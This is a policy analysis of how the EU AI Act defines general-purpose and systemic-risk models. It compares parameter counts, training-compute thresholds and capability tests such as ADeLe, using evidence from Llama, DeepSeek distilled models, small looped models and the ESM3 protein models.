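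A threshold of 10^26 FLOP might also become outdated quickly. Only two models on Epoch AI's list, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above that level, although eight have no numerical estimate. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that 10 notable models would exceed that level by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

The Commission included a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which cites an internal note seen by the news service MLex. The note gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission hadn't committed to one. The Digital Omnibus did not change Article 51, and in September 2026 *Beyond Training* still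 listed the 10^25 presumption as in force.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Besides imposing fines, the European Commission can now demand information, request access to a model for evaluation, require measures to reduce risk, and ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It describes technical dialogue with providers as its "first tool of choice" and keeps the formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough.

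The AI Office has modest resources. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the staff of the evaluation unit at 36. The office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other providers' models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. These could help it find providers that haven't come forward.

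The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. They went to more than 30 companies, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission didn't name the recipients and skipped some providers because it had already been in close dialogue with them.

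Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects providers to have checked their models by now against the criteria for both general-purpose AI and systemic risk. Mätzler adds that providers of systemic-risk models received further questions about their Article 55 duties.

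## How well does a parameter count track generality?

Within a family of similar models, those with more parameters tend to be more capable across a wide range of tasks. Parameter count is a much poorer guide when comparing models from different families, where one with 7 billion parameters can do about as well as one with 405 billion. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), another study in the Joint Research Centre's collection, provides the most direct evidence on both points.

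### Measuring generality directly

Burden and colleagues start from a list of 14 cognitive abilities and choose four domains that they think a general-purpose model needs:

- attention and search, or finding the relevant items in a mass of information;
- comprehension and expression;
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, which includes generalising from examples;
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

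They accept that a different selection could be defensible.

The evaluators score models in each domain using a procedure called Annotated Demand Levels (ADeLe), which draws on more than 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks. A language model follows fixed rubrics to rate how demanding each question is in each domain. A question might need little searching but a lot of logic. The evaluators then work out how often a model succeeds at each level of demand in a domain, leaving out questions that demand more than that level in any other domain. Otherwise, a model might seem bad at searching only because the questions also contained hard arithmetic. A model's score in a domain is the level at which it succeeds 50% of the time, and the average across domains is a rough measure of generality.

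These are the average scores for two families of models:

| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | Score | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.61 | 1.5 billion | 2.85 |
| 3 billion | 2.35 | 7 billion | 3.68 |
| 11 billion | 2.63 | 14 billion | 4.13 |
| 90 billion | 3.63 | 32 billion | 4.40 |
| 405 billion | 3.73 | | |

Meta released the Llama models in 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the others by training existing Qwen models to imitate the output of R1, its much larger reasoning model, and released them in January 2025. The comparison still holds, though all of these models are now old.

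Scores rise with size in both families, though the gains shrink. Going from 1 billion to 3 billion parameters adds 0.74 to the Llama score, while going from 90 billion to 405 billion adds only 0.10. The differences between the families are just as large. The distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scores higher than the Llama model with 11 billion, and the distilled model with 7 billion scores almost the same as the largest Llama model, which has 58 times as many parameters.

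Burden and colleagues also plot ability against training compute, but the plot doesn't show whether the Commission's 10^23 FLOP test tracks generality better than a parameter count does. Its compute axis ends at 10^22 FLOP, whereas Epoch AI's estimate for the largest Llama model is several thousand times that.

The study suggests that a score of 4.0 fits what regulators would expect of a "competent" model, though it doesn't recommend a cut-off for calling a model general-purpose. At 4.0, the distilled model with 14 billion parameters would count as general-purpose, but the Llama model with 405 billion would not. (The study's text cites GPT-4o as an example of a model that passes at 4.0, but GPT-4o's average in the results is 3.90.) The two smallest models in the table both satisfy Recital 98's size condition, but they would fail at any cut-off between 3 and 4, the range the study assumes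 for its experiment. Including the smallest Llama model would require a cut-off of about 1.6.

This is weaker evidence against the recital than it may seem, because 4.0 could be a very demanding standard. Burden and colleagues propose calibrating the scale so that one person in 10^l can do a task at level l, though they haven't yet done so for these scores. On such a scale, a model scoring 4.0 would succeed half the time at tasks that only one person in 10,000 can do. Article 3(63) requires a model to perform tasks competently, and most competent people would fail this test.

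### Data and training method

Size can't explain why the distilled models did so much better than the Llama models. DeepSeek taught the distilled models to write out long chains of reasoning, so they also use more computing power for each answer. More recent small models have taken this approach further. According to *VibeThinker-3B* (2026), a model with 3 billion parameters clearly outperformed a group of reasoning models with up to about 14 billion.

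The same model still trailed large general models on tests that depend on knowledge. The need to store knowledge may be the best reason to expect a link between size and generality. A small model can learn a method of reasoning that works on many problems, but storing facts about many subjects takes more parameters.

Results for models close to the one-billion line are mixed. *Models for minimalist RAG* (2026) describes B1ade-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model that answers questions from documents supplied to it. Trained on carefully chosen data, it beat a Qwen-2.5 model with 50% more parameters on three tasks. But the other models tested with fewer than 2 billion parameters, except for a Llama model, scored at or near zero on some tasks. They repeated the source text, echoed the answer options or got the format wrong. The low scores are partly due to strict grading, which required an exact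 match. Even so, these models couldn't reliably follow instructions, so it is hard to call them competent at a wide range of tasks, as Recital 98 would if they were trained on enough data.

*Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) reports on a model with only 12 million parameters, which makes up for its size by running each token through the same layers repeatedly. It scored 35.42 on the 2026 leaderboard of BabyLM, a contest for models trained on small amounts of text, only slightly below the 37.38 scored by a baseline model with 124 million parameters. But neither model is close to being a general assistant. The 600-million-parameter model in the Commission's annex, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens, is a better candidate for a general model with fewer than a billion parameters.

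Recital 98 doesn't address models below a billion parameters, so the indicator misses capable small models, and it will probably miss more as training methods improve. The recital's condition that a model be trained on a large amount of data helps only a little, because it concerns quantity, and much of the progress in small models comes from better data and from imitating larger models. Training compute has the same weakness as an indicator of generality.

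Some evidence also suggests that size matters most among small models. *6G-Bench* (2026) tested models on managing future mobile networks. Scores differed little among the very large models but dropped among the small ones, and the smallest were too unreliable for decisions about the network. If this pattern is typical, a low parameter threshold is more informative than a high one, though this doesn't show that one billion is the right number.

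### Which parameters count?

Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* that a developer can change a model's parameter count a good deal without changing what the model can do. Adding experts to a mixture-of-experts model increases the total without necessarily making the model more capable. Pruning removes parameters after training, often with little loss of capability.

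Recital 98 does not specify whether to count all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model or only those active for each token. The total overstates how much of the model is used at once, while the active count leaves out what the model has stored in the experts that other tokens use. The choice changes the outcome only for models with more than a billion parameters in total but fewer than a billion active, which is a fairly narrow group.

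Models that reuse their layers, such as the one in *Looped GPT-BERT*, have the opposite problem, because their parameter counts understate how much computation they do. A model that runs each token through all of its 400 million parameters four times does roughly as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model with 1.6 billion parameters, but its count is 400 million however one counts them.

A company would gain little by pruning a model from 1.1 billion parameters to 950 million so that Recital 98 no longer applies, because a pruned model that can do the same tasks still meets the definition of a general-purpose AI model. The Commission's compute test handles all three cases better than the recital does. It counts the operations a model performs in training, including repeated passes through the same layers, and pruning a finished model doesn't reduce that count.

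### Large models for a single field

A model can have many billions of parameters and still work in only one field. ESM3, a family of protein models, is the best test case. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. ESM3 learns to predict hidden parts of a protein's sequence, structure or function, which is much the same kind of self-supervision used to train language models.

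Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, give these figures for the three sizes:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Above a billion parameters? | Above 10^23 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | about 320 billion | 2.7 × 10^21 | Yes | No |
| 7.7 billion | about 550 billion | 2.5 × 10^22 | Yes | No |
| 98.5 billion | about 1.8 trillion | 1.07 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes |

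Within this family, too, larger models perform better. Hayes and colleagues tested the models on difficult design problems that required certain amino acids to be in exact positions. After fine-tuning, the largest model solved about 66% of them, the middle one 37% and the smallest 19%. All three work only on proteins, so the larger models are better at protein design but not useful in more fields. A related family, described in Biohub's *ESM Cambrian*, has models with 300 million, 600 million and 6 billion parameters. It would be strange to call only the largest general when all three do the same job.

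Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that the Act covers ESM3. They note that even the smallest version has more than a billion parameters, and that ESM3 can, with little retraining, generate new proteins, predict their structure, find a sequence that fits a given structure, and label what a protein does. The Act doesn't say whether generality within one field is enough, but they point out that Annex XIII mentions biological sequences and Recital 110 mentions biological weapons, which suggests that the legislators had such models in mind.

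The main obstacle is the condition on output in the Commission's guidelines, because ESM3 doesn't generate text, speech, images or video. Its developers call it a "language model" in Biohub's announcement, *ESM3*, but Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the guidelines mean human language and therefore exclude it. They add that it receives no human language as input. This is slightly too strong, since users can prompt it with a fixed set of keywords for a protein's function, though accepting keywords is very different from generating language.

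The argument from risk doesn't settle whether ESM3 is general. A model can be dangerous because it is good at one thing, and the Act's duties on systemic risk cover only models that are already general-purpose. That may be a gap in the law, but it isn't evidence that protein design covers a wide range of distinct tasks. If several tasks within one science were enough, a weather model that forecasts rain, wind and temperature could also qualify, but the Commission explicitly treats weather models as too narrow.

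Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the Commission could designate ESM3 under the existing articles or drop the language condition from its guidelines. Legislators could also amend the Act so that a model can have systemic risk without being general-purpose. Dropping the language condition would do less than Qureshi and colleagues expect. They are most worried about the smallest version, which anyone can download, and they attribute 10^24 FLOP to it, but that figure is for the largest version. The smallest used about 1/37 of the Commission's compute threshold, so it would still fall short without the language condition, and the Commission would have to treat it as an exception.

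Recommendation models, which choose what to show users of online shops and social networks, can also be very large because they store a long list of numbers for every user and product. They usually learn from records of what people clicked, so Recital 98's condition that a model be trained using self-supervision should exclude many of them, but it doesn't exclude ESM3.

### What a simple number is good for

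A developer knows the number of parameters before training starts, and anyone with access to the finished model can count them almost for free. Heim and Koessler compare this and other metrics that regulators could use. They describe their ratings as a first pass:

| Metric | Link to risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of circumvention | Known before training? | Ease of outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
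| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes | High |
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium |

Compute does at least as well as the parameter count in every column. Heim and Koessler also argue that the parameter count adds little once the compute is known, because developers tend to choose the model size that makes the best use of their compute. This is less true of small models, which developers often train for far longer than the best use of compute would suggest.

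The ratings concern the risk of large-scale harm, so they don't carry over directly to generality. Compute may be a somewhat better sign of generality. Erben and colleagues, including Heim, report that compute helps predict average performance over many tasks but is unreliable for any single task. Generality is closer to average performance than to performance on one task. They also warn that the link between compute and capability has weakened, partly because models now do more of their computation when answering and train more on data generated by other models.

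A rough indicator is easier to defend when its mistakes do little harm. If a model with a billion parameters wrongly counts as general, its provider takes on the Article 53 duties, which are mostly paperwork. These duties are a nuisance for a small company, but they require much less work than the duties for models with systemic risk.

The European Commission allows exceptions to its criterion in both directions, but they probably work better for narrow models wrongly counted as general than for capable small models wrongly left out. A provider has a reason to object to the first mistake but no reason to report the second, and the AI Office may never look for it. Companies that build on a model left out this way would then lack the information about its limits that Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to give them.

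### Would capability tests be better?

Article 3(63) is about what a model can do, so the obvious alternative to counting parameters is to test that. Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023), in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, examined several ways to do this while the Act was still a draft. One proposal was to count a system as general if it could do, say, ten tasks on an official EU list. The result would depend heavily on how finely the list divided work. O*NET, an American database of occupations, contains 19,500 task statements but also groups work into about 300 broader activities. In the longer list, recommending economic policies and advising on them are separate tasks.

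A performance standard excludes tasks that a model does badly, but someone has to choose the tests and the pass mark. Uuk and colleagues also warn that developers might misrepresent what their systems can do to avoid scrutiny. On a test of generality, developers could do this by failing on purpose, but they would find it much harder to hide parameters.

A test like ADeLe would take little computing power. If a model with 1 billion parameters answers 16,000 questions and writes 1,000 tokens for each, it uses about 3 × 10^16 FLOP. One A100 chip could do this in under two minutes at peak speed, and perhaps in an hour or so in practice. Burden and colleagues have already rated the questions, so a provider wouldn't need to rate them again.

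The human comparison is more expensive. Burden and colleagues suggest using hundreds of questions in each domain and collecting dozens of answers to each of the easier ones, which comes to roughly 10,000 answers or more. This method isn't practical for the hardest levels, because confirming that one person in 100,000 can solve a problem would take around 100,000 people. For those levels, they propose extrapolating from easier questions or recruiting experts. They don't settle which people to compare models with, a choice that could change the results considerably.

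A public body could pay for most of this once and share the results, so the cost needn't fall on small providers. Some costs would recur, because questions leak into training data and need replacing, and somebody has to run the tests under controlled conditions so that developers can't rig them. Burden and colleagues don't estimate any of these costs. A provider would also have to train its model before it could find out whether it had duties, whereas it can work out the parameter count and estimate the compute in advance.

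For these reasons, Heim and Koessler recommend using compute as a first filter and testing capabilities afterwards. Their recommendation concerns systemic risk, but the same order makes sense for generality, with tests reserved for models whose status is in doubt. Someone would still have to choose the test score at which a model counts as general-purpose. Of the 15 models that Burden and colleagues scored, eight would qualify at a cut-off of 3.5 and only four at 4.0.
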